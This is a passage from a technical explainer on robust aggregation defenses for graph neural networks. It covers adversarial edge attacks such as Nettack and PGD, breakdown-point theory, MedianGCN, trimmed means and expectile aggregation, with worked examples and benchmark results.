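# Robust aggregation in graph neural networks

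## Message passing and attacks on a graph's edges

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as accounts in a social network or papers that cite one another. It classifies each item using the item's own attributes and an average of its neighbours' attributes. Averaging improves accuracy when neighbours tend to resemble each other, but an attacker can add a few false links to pull the average towards the wrong class. Robust aggregation defenses replace the average with a summary, such as a median, that a minority of bad neighbours cannot move arbitrarily far.

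The usual example is a citation network, in which each node is a paper, each edge is a citation between two papers, and each node has a feature vector that records which words occur in the paper. The papers fall into classes by topic. In node classification, the model receives the whole graph, all the feature vectors and the labels of a few nodes, and predicts the remaining labels. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) did this with 20 labelled papers per class. On Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers, its graph convolutional network (GCN) reached an accuracy of 81.5%. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses the features and ignores the edges, reached 55.1%, so the citations carry a good deal of the information when labels are this scarce.

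### The layer of a graph convolutional network

A GCN keeps one vector per node and updates all of them layer by layer. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Adding the identity matrix, $\tilde A = A + I$, makes every node a neighbour of itself. Let $\tilde D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one. The layer is then

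$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Row $v$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the input features. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The product $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. Its effect is easier to see for a single node:

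$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_u}}\; h_u^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. Each node's vector is multiplied by $W^{(l)}$ to form a message. Node $v$ then sums its own message and those of its neighbours, weighting the message from node $u$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}$. This sum is the aggregation, and the whole process is called message passing.

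Suppose $v$ has four neighbours and each of them also has four. Every weight is then 1/5, and the aggregation is the plain mean of five messages. A neighbour with 19 neighbours of its own would get the weight $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 20} = 0.1$, half as much. With unequal degrees the weights need not sum to 1, so "weighted sum" is more accurate, but "mean" is the usual term in the literature. The weighted sum equals the weighted mean times the total weight, which is positive, so the two always have the same sign.

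Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two such layers and turns the final scores into class probabilities. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away, so an attacker can influence the prediction without changing any of the node's own edges.

### Edges as data points

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, start from the observation that, in this sum, inserting an edge at node $v$ adds one data point to the sample that $v$ averages, and deleting an edge removes one. (Either change also rescales the other weights slightly by altering $\tilde d_v$, and because edges have no direction it affects the nodes at both ends.) Defending against the attack therefore means estimating the centre of a sample when somebody has tampered with part of it. Robust statistics has studied this problem using location estimators,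 which are rules that summarise a set of points by one central point. A single sufficiently extreme point can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs that an attacker must control to move an estimate arbitrarily far, tends to zero as the sample grows.

In a small example, a node has four neighbours, and the sign of the equally weighted mean of its own message and theirs decides its class. The five messages are the numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the mean is 1.0 and the class is positive. If an attacker links the node to two others whose messages are −4, the seven values sum to −3, the mean falls to −0.43, and the class flips. One such neighbour would not be enough, because the mean would still be 0.17. Deleting edges could not flip the class, because all five original values are positive, so the mean of any subset of them is also positive.

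Real attacks also add more edges than they delete. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, counted the changes made by Metattack, an algorithm from Zügner and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). On a citation graph with 5,069 edges, with changes limited to 5% of that number, Metattack added 226 edges and deleted 27. On Citeseer, another citation graph, it added 181 and deleted 2. Deletions made up a larger share of the changes when the limit was higher (981 additions and 287 deletions at 25% on the first graph). Most of the new edges joined papers with dissimilar features and different classes, which the −4s represent in the example.

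The example makes the attack look easier than it is in one respect, because an attacker who can only change edges cannot set a message to −4. They have to find existing nodes whose messages already lie far out on the wrong side. Such nodes seem to exist in practice. Geisler and colleagues plotted the incoming messages for one node under attack and found that outliers making up about 25% of the inputs pushed the aggregate outside the region spanned by the clean messages.

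### Attack settings and budgets

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right)$$

where $f$ is the network, $\theta^*$ its trained parameters, $X$ the features, $y$ the true labels and $\Phi(A)$ the set of graphs within the attacker's budget. The loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ rises as the predictions get worse. (From here on, $\tilde A$ is the attacked graph and no longer the matrix with self-links.) In an evasion attack the defender has already trained on the clean graph, and $\theta^*$ stays fixed. In a poisoning attack the change comes first and the defender trains on the altered graph, so $\theta^*$ itself depends on $\tilde A$. Poisoning is harder to compute, since the attacker has to anticipate the outcome of training.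 Metattack does so by differentiating through the training procedure.

Whether poisoning or evasion is more realistic depends on the application. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued that poisoning is more realistic for the citation-network task, because the test nodes are already part of the graph during training. Evasion fits better when new nodes arrive after training.

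A local attack targets one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower the accuracy over all test nodes. For local attacks, the budget is usually a share of the target's degree, so at 70% an attacker may change seven edges of a node with ten neighbours. The two insertions in the example come to 50%, and Mujkanovic and colleagues tested budgets up to 200%. For global attacks, the budget is a share of all edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested up to 15%, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still uses 10%. On a graph with 5,069 edges, 5% is 253 edges, or about one for every ten nodes. A good attack concentrates these changes on nodes that are already close to changing class, whereas spreading them evenly would be harmless.

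How alarming a result looks depends heavily on the attack's budget. The 2018 study introduced Nettack, a local attack that greedily picks the most damaging change to an edge or a feature at each step. The study allowed each target a number of changes equal to its degree plus two. On its Cora graph, the share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%, even though the GCN was trained afresh on the attacked graph. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes lowered the share only to 61%. If Nettack uses its whole budget on insertions, a node with four neighbours receives six false messages and five genuine ones, including its own, so the false messages are a majority and no median could help.

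*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports less dramatic results when the attacker can make only one change per target. Among nodes that a GCN had classified correctly before the attack, Nettack caused it to misclassify 29.6% on Cora by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning, and 28.1% and 36.4% on Citeseer. One change is therefore enough for roughly a third of the targets, which is still a poor result for mean aggregation.

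Ngo and colleagues also object to how earlier studies picked their targets. Those studies usually chose the ten nodes that the model classifies most confidently, the ten it classifies correctly by the smallest margin, and twenty at random. This selection tends to leave out nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack because a single message has less effect on the mean of many. Adding one message of −4 to five messages with a mean of 1.0 lowers the mean to 0.17, but adding it to 101 messages with the same mean lowers it only to 0.95. Zügner and colleagues had found only a slight advantage for high-degree nodes, with 5% of those above degree 100 surviving the attack, compared with 0.3% of those with at most five neighbours. The two findings are compatible because Zügner and colleagues' attack budget grew with a node's degree, which cancelled most of the protection.

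### What the attacker knows

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the false edges using another model, usually an undefended GCN, and then applies them to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes them on the defended model itself, with full knowledge of its parameters and defenses. Researchers disagree about which to use. Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks tailored to a defense's core mechanism from their benchmark because, they argue, neither side knows the other's model in practice. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue, in effect, that surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a defense is robust. Any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. A certificate, which is a proof that no change within the attacker's budget alters a prediction, gives a lower bound. Adaptive attacks seem better for judging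 an aggregation rule, because the claim being tested is that bad neighbours cannot move the estimate far, whoever chose them.

An MLP ignores edges, so attacks on them can't affect it, and its accuracy serves as a minimum standard for all these comparisons. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack could reduce the accuracy of graph neural networks below that of a similar baseline. The defender would then do better to ignore the graph, so Mujkanovic and colleagues stop counting a model's robustness to global attacks once its accuracy falls to the MLP's. This standard applies only to attacks on edges, because an attacker who can alter the features can fool an MLP too.

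### Projected gradient descent

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it in the small steps that gradient methods take. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack assigns every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped, where a flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. Each step shifts all the probabilities slightly in the direction that most harms the classifier. If their sum then exceeds the budget for flips, a projection step subtracts the same amount from each and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, with the amount chosen so that the total meets the budget. Finally, the algorithm samples several graphs from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that respects the budget.

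PGD is an adaptive attack if it takes gradients through the defended model, and a transfer attack if it takes them through a plain GCN. Many papers report only that they used PGD, which, according to Mujkanovic and colleagues, almost always means the transfer attack.

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, about 3.1 million for a graph of 2,485 nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) put the requirement at around 20 GB for PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 nodes. They also found that the usual attack loss, average cross-entropy, wastes much of a global budget on nodes the model already gets wrong. Losses that favour nodes near the boundary between classes could double the strength of the attack.

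### The usual test graphs

Most of the evidence on robust aggregation comes from two small citation graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues give these figures for the versions they used:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average degree | Edges within one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.08 | 80% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.48 | 74% |

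Papers use dataset names inconsistently. Jin and colleagues use "Cora" for a graph with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, while the "Cora-ML" of Zügner and colleagues has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. The 2,485-node graph is probably part of Kipf and Welling's Cora, since both have 1,433 features. Accuracies reported under the same name in different papers may therefore come from different graphs.

Cora ML and Citeseer are both sparse, so a robust estimator receives few messages at each node. An average node on Cora ML aggregates about five messages, including its own, as in the example. Adding two false edges would make them 29% of its inputs. Even before an attack, one edge in five on Cora ML and one in four on Citeseer joins papers of different classes.

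## Breakdown point, medians and trimmed means

In the running example, two false messages at −4 lowered the mean of a node's seven messages to −0.43 and flipped its class. The median is 0.9, which gives the right class. Robust statistics has two standard measures of this difference, the breakdown point and the maximum bias, and both apply to a graph network's aggregation step with little change.

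### Breakdown point and maximum bias

Let $X=\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ be the clean inputs and $t$ a location estimator. An attacker replaces up to $m$ of the inputs with any values they like, which turns $X$ into $X'$. The maximum bias is the largest shift that the attacker can cause in this way:

$$b(m;X,t)=\sup_{X'}\,\lVert t(X')-t(X)\rVert$$

(The symbol sup means the least upper bound, which may be infinite.) The breakdown point is then the smallest $m/n$ for which this shift has no limit:

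$$\epsilon^*(t,X)=\frac1n\,\min\{m : b(m;X,t)=\infty\}$$

Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1+c$ moves the mean by $c/n$, which grows without bound as $c$ grows, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$. The weighted sum in a GCN is no more robust, because the same replacement shifts it by $c$ times the weight of the replaced message, and the weights are always positive.

The median, by contrast, stays within the range of the clean values when fewer than half of the inputs are replaced. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives its possible range when the number of inputs is odd, $n=2k-1$. After $m<k$ replacements, the median lies between $x_{(k-m)}$ and $x_{(k+m)}$, where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest clean value. The five genuine messages in the example are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so $k=3$. One replacement can move the median to 0.9 or 1.1 at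 most, a bias of 0.1, and two can move it to 0.8 or 1.2, a bias of 0.2. With three, the attacker can set the median to any value, so the breakdown point is 3/5.

*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) credits the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis, and the simpler version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the concept of a breakdown point back to work by Hodges from 1967.

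*Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) and lecture notes by Loh define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad inputs that leaves the bias finite, instead of the smallest that makes it infinite. By that convention, the mean has a breakdown point of 0, and the median of five values has 2/5 instead of 3/5. The two conventions always differ by one input, which matters for a node with four neighbours but is negligible for a thousand measurements.

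For large samples, it is easier to work with distributions. Geisler and colleagues use the maximum bias curve

$$B(\epsilon)=\sup_H\,\lVert t(D)-t\big((1-\epsilon)D+\epsilon H\big)\rVert$$

where $D$ is the distribution of clean data, $H$ is any distribution the attacker chooses, and $\epsilon$ is the share of data that comes from $H$. Peter Huber had used mixtures of this form in 1964 to judge estimators by their worst-case variance.

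The curve for the median is easy to work out if the clean data follow a standard normal distribution. The worst $H$ puts all its mass far out on one side, say the right. The median $q$ of the mixture then has to satisfy $(1-\epsilon)\Phi(q)=\tfrac12$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and so

$$B(\epsilon)=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\epsilon)}\right)$$

Bad data can shift the median by up to 0.14 standard deviations when they make up 10% of the inputs, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. At 50%, the shift has no limit. The breakdown point is this 50% threshold, so it doesn't measure the smaller shifts below it. An attacker who controls 40% of the inputs can move the median by almost a full standard deviation without breaking it, which may or may not be enough to change a node's predicted class.

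### The limit of one half

An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the output. The mean, median and trimmed mean all have this property. No translation-equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point than the median. Oja's version of the proof is only a few lines long.

Corrupting half of an even number of inputs, $n=2k$, is enough to break any translation-equivariant estimator $t$. From a clean sample $X$, an attacker can produce a sample $A$ by adding $c>0$ to the first $k$ inputs, or a sample $B$ by subtracting $c$ from the last $k$ instead. Adding $c$ to every value in $B$ gives $A$, so $t(A)-t(B)=c$. At least one of $t(A)$ and $t(B)$ is therefore $c/2$ or further from the clean estimate $t(X)$, and $c$ can be arbitrarily large.

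The reason is clearer in a sample that Davies and Gather discuss, which consists of the values 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the same three values shifted by a large amount $\lambda$. Nothing in the six numbers indicates which three are genuine, so no rule that treats all locations alike can pick the right half.

For odd $n$, the argument requires one more input. The general bound is $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Rousseeuw (2005), in a second *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits this bound to Donoho's 1982 work and notes that it is sharp. The median attains it. With five inputs the bound is 3/5, so "one half" is strictly the limit for large samples.

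Davies and Gather conclude that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among equivariant estimators. A rule that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, as Oja points out, because nothing can move it. Davies and Gather add that anyone who knows the range of possible values in advance can also reach 1 with a sensible estimator. A mean clipped to the interval from −10 to 10, for example, can never move by more than 20. In a neural network, passing the ordinary mean through a bounded function such as a sigmoid would give it a breakdown point of 1, but an attacker with one extreme message could still drive the output from one end of its range to the other.

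### Inserting inputs and replacing them

So far the attacker has replaced genuine inputs. Someone who adds edges to a graph leaves the genuine messages in place and puts false ones beside them. According to *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median*, Donoho and Huber defined a breakdown point for each case in 1983. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, use the version for insertions:

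$$\epsilon^{+}(t,X)=\min_{m}\left\{\frac{m}{n+m} : \sup_{|Z|=m}|t(X\cup Z)-t(X)|=\infty\right\}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of $m$ inserted inputs, and the denominator counts all inputs the node aggregates after the attack. A single insertion can break the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$.

The limit is now exactly one half for every $n$. Suppose the attacker inserts a copy of all $n$ clean inputs $X$, shifted by $c$. The same combined set would result if the shifted copy were genuine and the attacker had inserted $X$. If $n$ insertions could never move the estimate by more than some finite amount $b$, the estimate for the combined set would have to lie within $b$ of both $t(X)$ and $t(X)+c$, which is impossible once $c$ exceeds $2b$. So $n$ insertions break every translation-equivariant estimator. The median stays bounded under fewer than $n$ insertions, because the genuine inputs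 are still the majority.

A node counts as one of its own inputs, so a node of degree $d$ has $n=d+1$ clean inputs. The thresholds for the median are then:

| Degree | Clean inputs | Replacements that break the median | Insertions that break the median | Insertions as a share of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 150% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 133% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 125% |
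| 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 120% |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 117% |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 114% |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 113% |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 111% |
| 10 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 110% |

A local budget equal to a node's degree is therefore always one insertion too small to break the median, whereas Nettack's original budget of the degree plus two is always large enough.

Deleting edges doesn't reduce the number of changes an attacker needs to break the median. Chen and colleagues note that deleting inputs cannot by itself produce an unbounded shift. If the attacker first deletes $k$ genuine edges, $n-k$ genuine messages remain, and breaking the median takes another $n-k$ insertions, which still makes $n$ changes in total.

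The column for replacements matters in a network with more than one layer, because an attacker can leave the target's own edges alone and add false edges to its neighbours. In this indirect attack, the target receives the same number of messages in the second layer, but some of them have new values. For a node of degree four, corrupting three of the five messages is enough to break the second-layer median. Corrupting a neighbour's message without limit requires breaking that neighbour's own median first, so the attack takes many false edges. The insertion counts in the table do not cover this attack, because they apply to a single aggregation whose genuine inputs the attacker has not changed.

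### Median and trimmed-mean aggregation

Chen and colleagues built two defenses directly on this theory. Each changes only the aggregation in a standard two-layer GCN. The median version is now usually called MedianGCN.

To update node $v$, the layer collects the vectors of $v$ and its neighbours. Let $N$ be their number, false neighbours included. For each coordinate separately, the layer sorts the $N$ numbers into $h_{(1)}\le\dots\le h_{(N)}$ and takes

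$$a_v=\begin{cases} h_{((N+1)/2)} & \text{if } N \text{ is odd}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\left(h_{(N/2)}+h_{(N/2+1)}\right) & \text{if } N \text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

The resulting vector is the coordinate-wise median. The rest of the layer is the same as in a GCN, except that it omits the degree-based weights, so every neighbour counts equally.

The trimmed mean also sorts each coordinate. It discards the $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor$ smallest and the $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor$ largest values, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, and averages the rest:

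$$a_v=\frac{1}{N-2\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor}\sum_{i=\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor+1}^{N-\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor}h_{(i)}$$

The trimmed mean discards $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor$ values from each end of the sample, so an attacker can break it with $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor+1$ extreme values at one end. Its breakdown point is therefore $(\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor+1)/N$, compared with about 1/2 for the median.

In the running example, $N=7$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the rule discards $\lfloor 1.4\rfloor=1$ value from each end, which removes one −4 and the 1.2. The remaining five values include the other −4 and sum to −0.2, so the trimmed mean is −0.04. That is much better than −0.43, but the node is still misclassified. With $\alpha=0.3$, the rule discards $\lfloor 2.1\rfloor=2$ values from each end, which removes both −4s and the two largest values. The mean of the remaining 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 is 0.9.

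A trimming share that seems large can thus be too small, partly because the false inputs enlarge the sample. With $n$ clean inputs, the trimmed mean withstands $m$ insertions as long as $m\le\alpha(n+m)$, or equivalently $m\le\alpha n/(1-\alpha)$. For the example's five clean inputs, that allows one insertion at $\alpha=0.2$, two at $\alpha=0.3$ and four at $\alpha=0.45$, which is as many as the median withstands.

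Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=0.45$ in their experiments, which makes the trimmed mean nearly the same as the median. For any $N$ up to 10, discarding $\lfloor0.45N\rfloor$ values from each end leaves one value if $N$ is odd and two if $N$ is even, and the mean of what remains is the median. The two first differ at $N=11$, where the trimmed mean averages three values. On a graph where an average node has about five inputs, most nodes get identical aggregates from both, so the trimmed-mean results add little independent evidence.

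Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that Luana Ruiz and colleagues introduced medians to graph networks in 2019 and 2020, in work on activation functions. Chen and colleagues' claimed contribution is the analysis of the median's robustness to false edges through its breakdown point.

### Results against Nettack

Before testing the defenses, Chen and colleagues measured how fragile the ordinary GCN is. They trained one on Cora and one on Citeseer and tried, for every node, every possible change to a single edge at that node. Inserting one edge at a node could change its predicted class for 79.6% of nodes on Cora and 84.7% on Citeseer. Deleting one edge could do so for only 14.3% and 13.8%. Allowing either kind of change gave the same totals as allowing insertions alone, so insertion could flip every node that deletion could. One edge could flip even a node of degree 12 whose whole two-hop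 neighbourhood belonged to its own class.

These shares are far higher than the 29.6% that Ngo and colleagues reported for one Nettack change on Cora. The exhaustive search probably explains much of the gap, because Nettack picks its edge using a simplified model and will often miss the most damaging one.

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used four citation graphs, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. After training, they attacked 1,000 random test nodes with Nettack, allowing between one and five edge changes per node. Direct attacks changed the target's own edges, and indirect attacks changed only edges elsewhere. The score for each model is $\sum_{q=1}^{5}q\,p_q$, where $p_q$ is the share of targets still classified correctly after $q$ changes, so the maximum score is 15.

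The comparison included RobustGCN, which represents nodes by Gaussian distributions, and two defenses that rely on the similarity of node features. One of them, Jaccard, deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training, and the other, SimPGCN, balances feature similarity against the graph's structure. The scores, averaged over five runs, were:

| Graph | Attack | GCN | RobustGCN | Jaccard | SimPGCN | Trimmed mean | Median |
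|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | direct | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML | direct | 2.95 | 3.03 | 4.32 | 2.97 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | direct | 1.98 | 2.02 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| PubMed | direct | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 2.35 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Cora | indirect | 9.50 | 10.11 | 10.79 | 11.27 | 11.53 | 11.52 |
| Cora-ML | indirect | 10.08 | 10.30 | 10.13 | 11.37 | 11.55 | 11.62 |
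| Citeseer | indirect | 7.81 | 9.11 | 8.71 | 9.44 | 9.03 | 9.43 |
| PubMed | indirect | 9.12 | 10.13 | 9.37 | 12.46 | 11.79 | 11.89 |

Under direct attack, the median scored 1.9 to 3.3 times as high as the GCN and beat every existing defense on all four graphs. Under indirect attack, the margins were smaller, and SimPGCN was slightly ahead of the median on Citeseer and clearly ahead on PubMed. The median lost essentially no accuracy on clean graphs, reaching 87.0% on Cora, compared with 86.6% for the GCN, and 86.0% on PubMed, compared with 85.7%.

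The direct results are less impressive in absolute terms, because most attacked nodes were still misclassified. Dividing a score by 15 gives an average accuracy that weights larger budgets more heavily. By that measure, the median's accuracy on attacked nodes was 31% on Cora, compared with 14% for the GCN, and 25% on PubMed, compared with 8%.

The breakdown point partly explains this pattern. Every node in these graphs has at least two inputs, including itself, so one insertion can never break a median. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' report that their defenses beat all the others at a budget of one. Five insertions break the median at every node of degree four or less, and such nodes make up a large part of a graph like Cora. But a bounded shift in the median can also change a node's predicted class, so breakdown is probably not the whole explanation.

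The scores may also overstate the median's robustness. Nettack plans its changes on a linearised GCN, which aggregates by a weighted sum, so for MedianGCN these were transfer attacks. An attack on a weighted sum works best with neighbours whose messages are as extreme as possible. Against a median, only the side on which an outlier falls matters. In the running example, two false messages at 0.7 would lower the median to 0.9, just as two at −4 do. An attacker who knew about the median could therefore choose from a much larger pool of nodes, and would look for ones whose messages fall on the harmful side in as many important coordinates as possible.

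### Medians of vectors

The theory above mostly covers single numbers, but the hidden vectors in Chen and colleagues' networks have 64 coordinates. Taking the median of each coordinate separately preserves the breakdown point, because an attacker must control half of the inputs to break even one coordinate. This method does have some odd side effects.

The coordinate-wise median can lie outside the convex hull of its inputs. For the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), each coordinate has the values 0, 0 and 1, so the median is the origin. The coordinates of every point in the convex hull sum to 1, so the origin lies outside it. A classifier that scored nodes by the sum of their coordinates would give each input a score of 1 and the median a score of 0, even with no attacker. Rousseeuw considers it natural to require that a very robust estimate lie inside the convex hull of its data.

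Citation graphs contain many vectors of this kind, since most words are absent from most papers. Chen and colleagues' formula aggregates before it multiplies by $W$, an order that matters for a median but not for a mean. Taken literally, the formula makes the first layer compute a median for each word, so a word registers only if at least half of the papers in the neighbourhood contain it. Rare words that are typical of a topic would mostly vanish. The high clean accuracies suggest that this did little harm in practice, or perhaps that the implementation multiplies first.

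The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the three points so that the direction (1,1,1) becomes the third axis gives each of them, and therefore their median, a third coordinate of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. The original median is the origin, which the rotation does not move, so the two medians are different points. The aggregate is therefore partly an artefact of the axes, although a network learns its coordinate system through $W$ and may be able to adapt to this during training.

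One could require a median to be affine equivariant, meaning that it transforms with the data under every affine change of coordinates, including stretching and shearing. *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices* (Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw, 1991) works out how requirements of this sort affect the breakdown point. They can lower it substantially. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) constructs an affine equivariant median for $d$ dimensions with a guaranteed breakdown point of only $1/(d+1)$, which can rise to 1/3 for symmetric data.

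In a graph network, an affine equivariant aggregator usually cannot be robust. Five messages in 64 dimensions will normally be affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space spanned by the others. For any reordering of such points, some invertible affine map carries each point to its new place. The map leaves the set of points unchanged, so an affine equivariant rule that ignores the order of its inputs must return a point that the map does not move. The mean is the only point fixed by all of these maps, so the rule must return the mean, which has the worst possible breakdown point. The medoid, the input with the smallest total distance to the others, meets the weaker requirement of equivariance under rotations and has the best possible breakdown point.

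Geisler and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that robust estimators designed for high-dimensional data failed to filter out many of the false edges. They suspected that a node has too few inputs for such methods.

The median also makes training harder. A small change to an input moves the median only if that input is the middle value, or one of the two middle values when the number of inputs is even, so the gradient in each coordinate reaches only one or two inputs. Different coordinates may select different inputs, so most neighbours contribute to at least one of the 64 coordinates, but each contributes to far fewer than under a mean. Geisler and colleagues tried a differentiable version of the coordinate-wise median that replaces sorting with a smooth approximation, but found it too slow for message passing, which repeats the operation at every node and layer.

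The median's formula contains no edge weights, so an attack such as PGD can't compute gradients with respect to them unless the attacker replaces the median with a smooth substitute. If MedianGCN withstands a gradient-based attack that lacks such a substitute, the attack may have failed only because it had no useful gradient.

### MedianGCN as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use MedianGCN as a baseline. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, tested it against SGA, an attack that changes edges after training, on four graphs of books and electronics products. The lead author, Jintang Li, also co-wrote the original MedianGCN paper. They report that ordinary GCNs collapsed under the attack, while robust models such as MedianGCN were more stable but well behind their own method, RTA. Under attack, RTA's accuracy was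 56.7%, 79.3%, 80.3% and 84.5% on the four graphs, between five and nine points below its results without an attack.

The comparison is a rather uneven test of aggregation rules. RTA searches for relevant nodes by text similarity as well as by position in the graph, and it encodes each text with a language model whose prompt warns that some neighbours may be misleading. Its advantage may come from this additional information and have little to do with how it combines messages.

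*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (Zhu and Lan, 2026) is a closer comparison because its ExpectileGCN also changes only the aggregation. An expectile minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the inputs, with weight $\tau$ for inputs above the estimate and $1-\tau$ for inputs below it. At $\tau=\tfrac12$ it is the mean. The network learns $\tau$ during training.

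On clean data, MedianGCN had the second-best average rank of nine models over 13 graphs (4.35), behind ExpectileGCN (2.96) and ahead of the GCN (5.19). MedianGCN was a little more accurate than the GCN on Cora (86.3% against 85.8%) and much more accurate on roman-empire, a graph whose edges mostly join different classes (78.6% against 68.2%). It was clearly less accurate on squirrel, where nodes have about 150 neighbours on average (44.0% against 51.4%). It also ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU for the largest graph, which has 48,921 nodes.

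Zhu and Lan then corrupted the data in 32 ways. They added Gaussian noise to all the features, randomly deleted up to 60% of the edges within classes, and added false edges between classes, up to 60% of the original number. Among six models, MedianGCN came fourth with an average rank of 3.83, better than the GCN's 4.76 but far behind ExpectileGCN's 1.88. The results varied considerably between graphs. On Cora, MedianGCN ranked 3.91 and the GCN 5.27, whereas on amazon-ratings the GCN was well ahead, with 2.41 against 5.20.

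ExpectileGCN's lead is surprising given its low breakdown point. An expectile gives every input a positive weight, so its breakdown point is only $1/n$. With $\tau=0.9$, the seven messages of the running example have an expectile of 0.79, which keeps the node in the right class. If the two false messages were at −40 instead of −4, the expectile would be −0.74. Zhu and Lan did not look for such cases, since their test used random noise and edge changes rather than ones chosen to defeat a particular model. Under random corruption, it seems that a flexible average can do better than an estimator built for the worst case.

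## The Soft Medoid, a differentiable robust average

The median in MedianGCN passes gradients to only one or two neighbours per coordinate, and its result depends on the choice of axes. In their 2020 paper, Geisler and colleagues wanted an estimator that avoided both problems, kept the same breakdown point, and was fast enough to run at every node and layer in every training step. The existing candidates were too slow or not differentiable. Besides the smoothed coordinate-wise median, they tried the minimum regularised covariance determinant, which searches for the subset of inputs with the tightest spread and takes its mean, but it was also too slow. They then built the Soft Medoid from a much simpler estimator.

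### The medoid and the geometric median

The median of a set of numbers minimises the total distance to them. Carrying this property over to vectors gives two estimators, the geometric median and the medoid:

$$t_{\text{GM}}(X)=\arg\min_{y\in\mathbb{R}^d}\sum_{j=1}^n\lVert x_j-y\rVert,\qquad t_{\text{medoid}}(X)=\arg\min_{y\in X}\sum_{j=1}^n\lVert x_j-y\rVert$$

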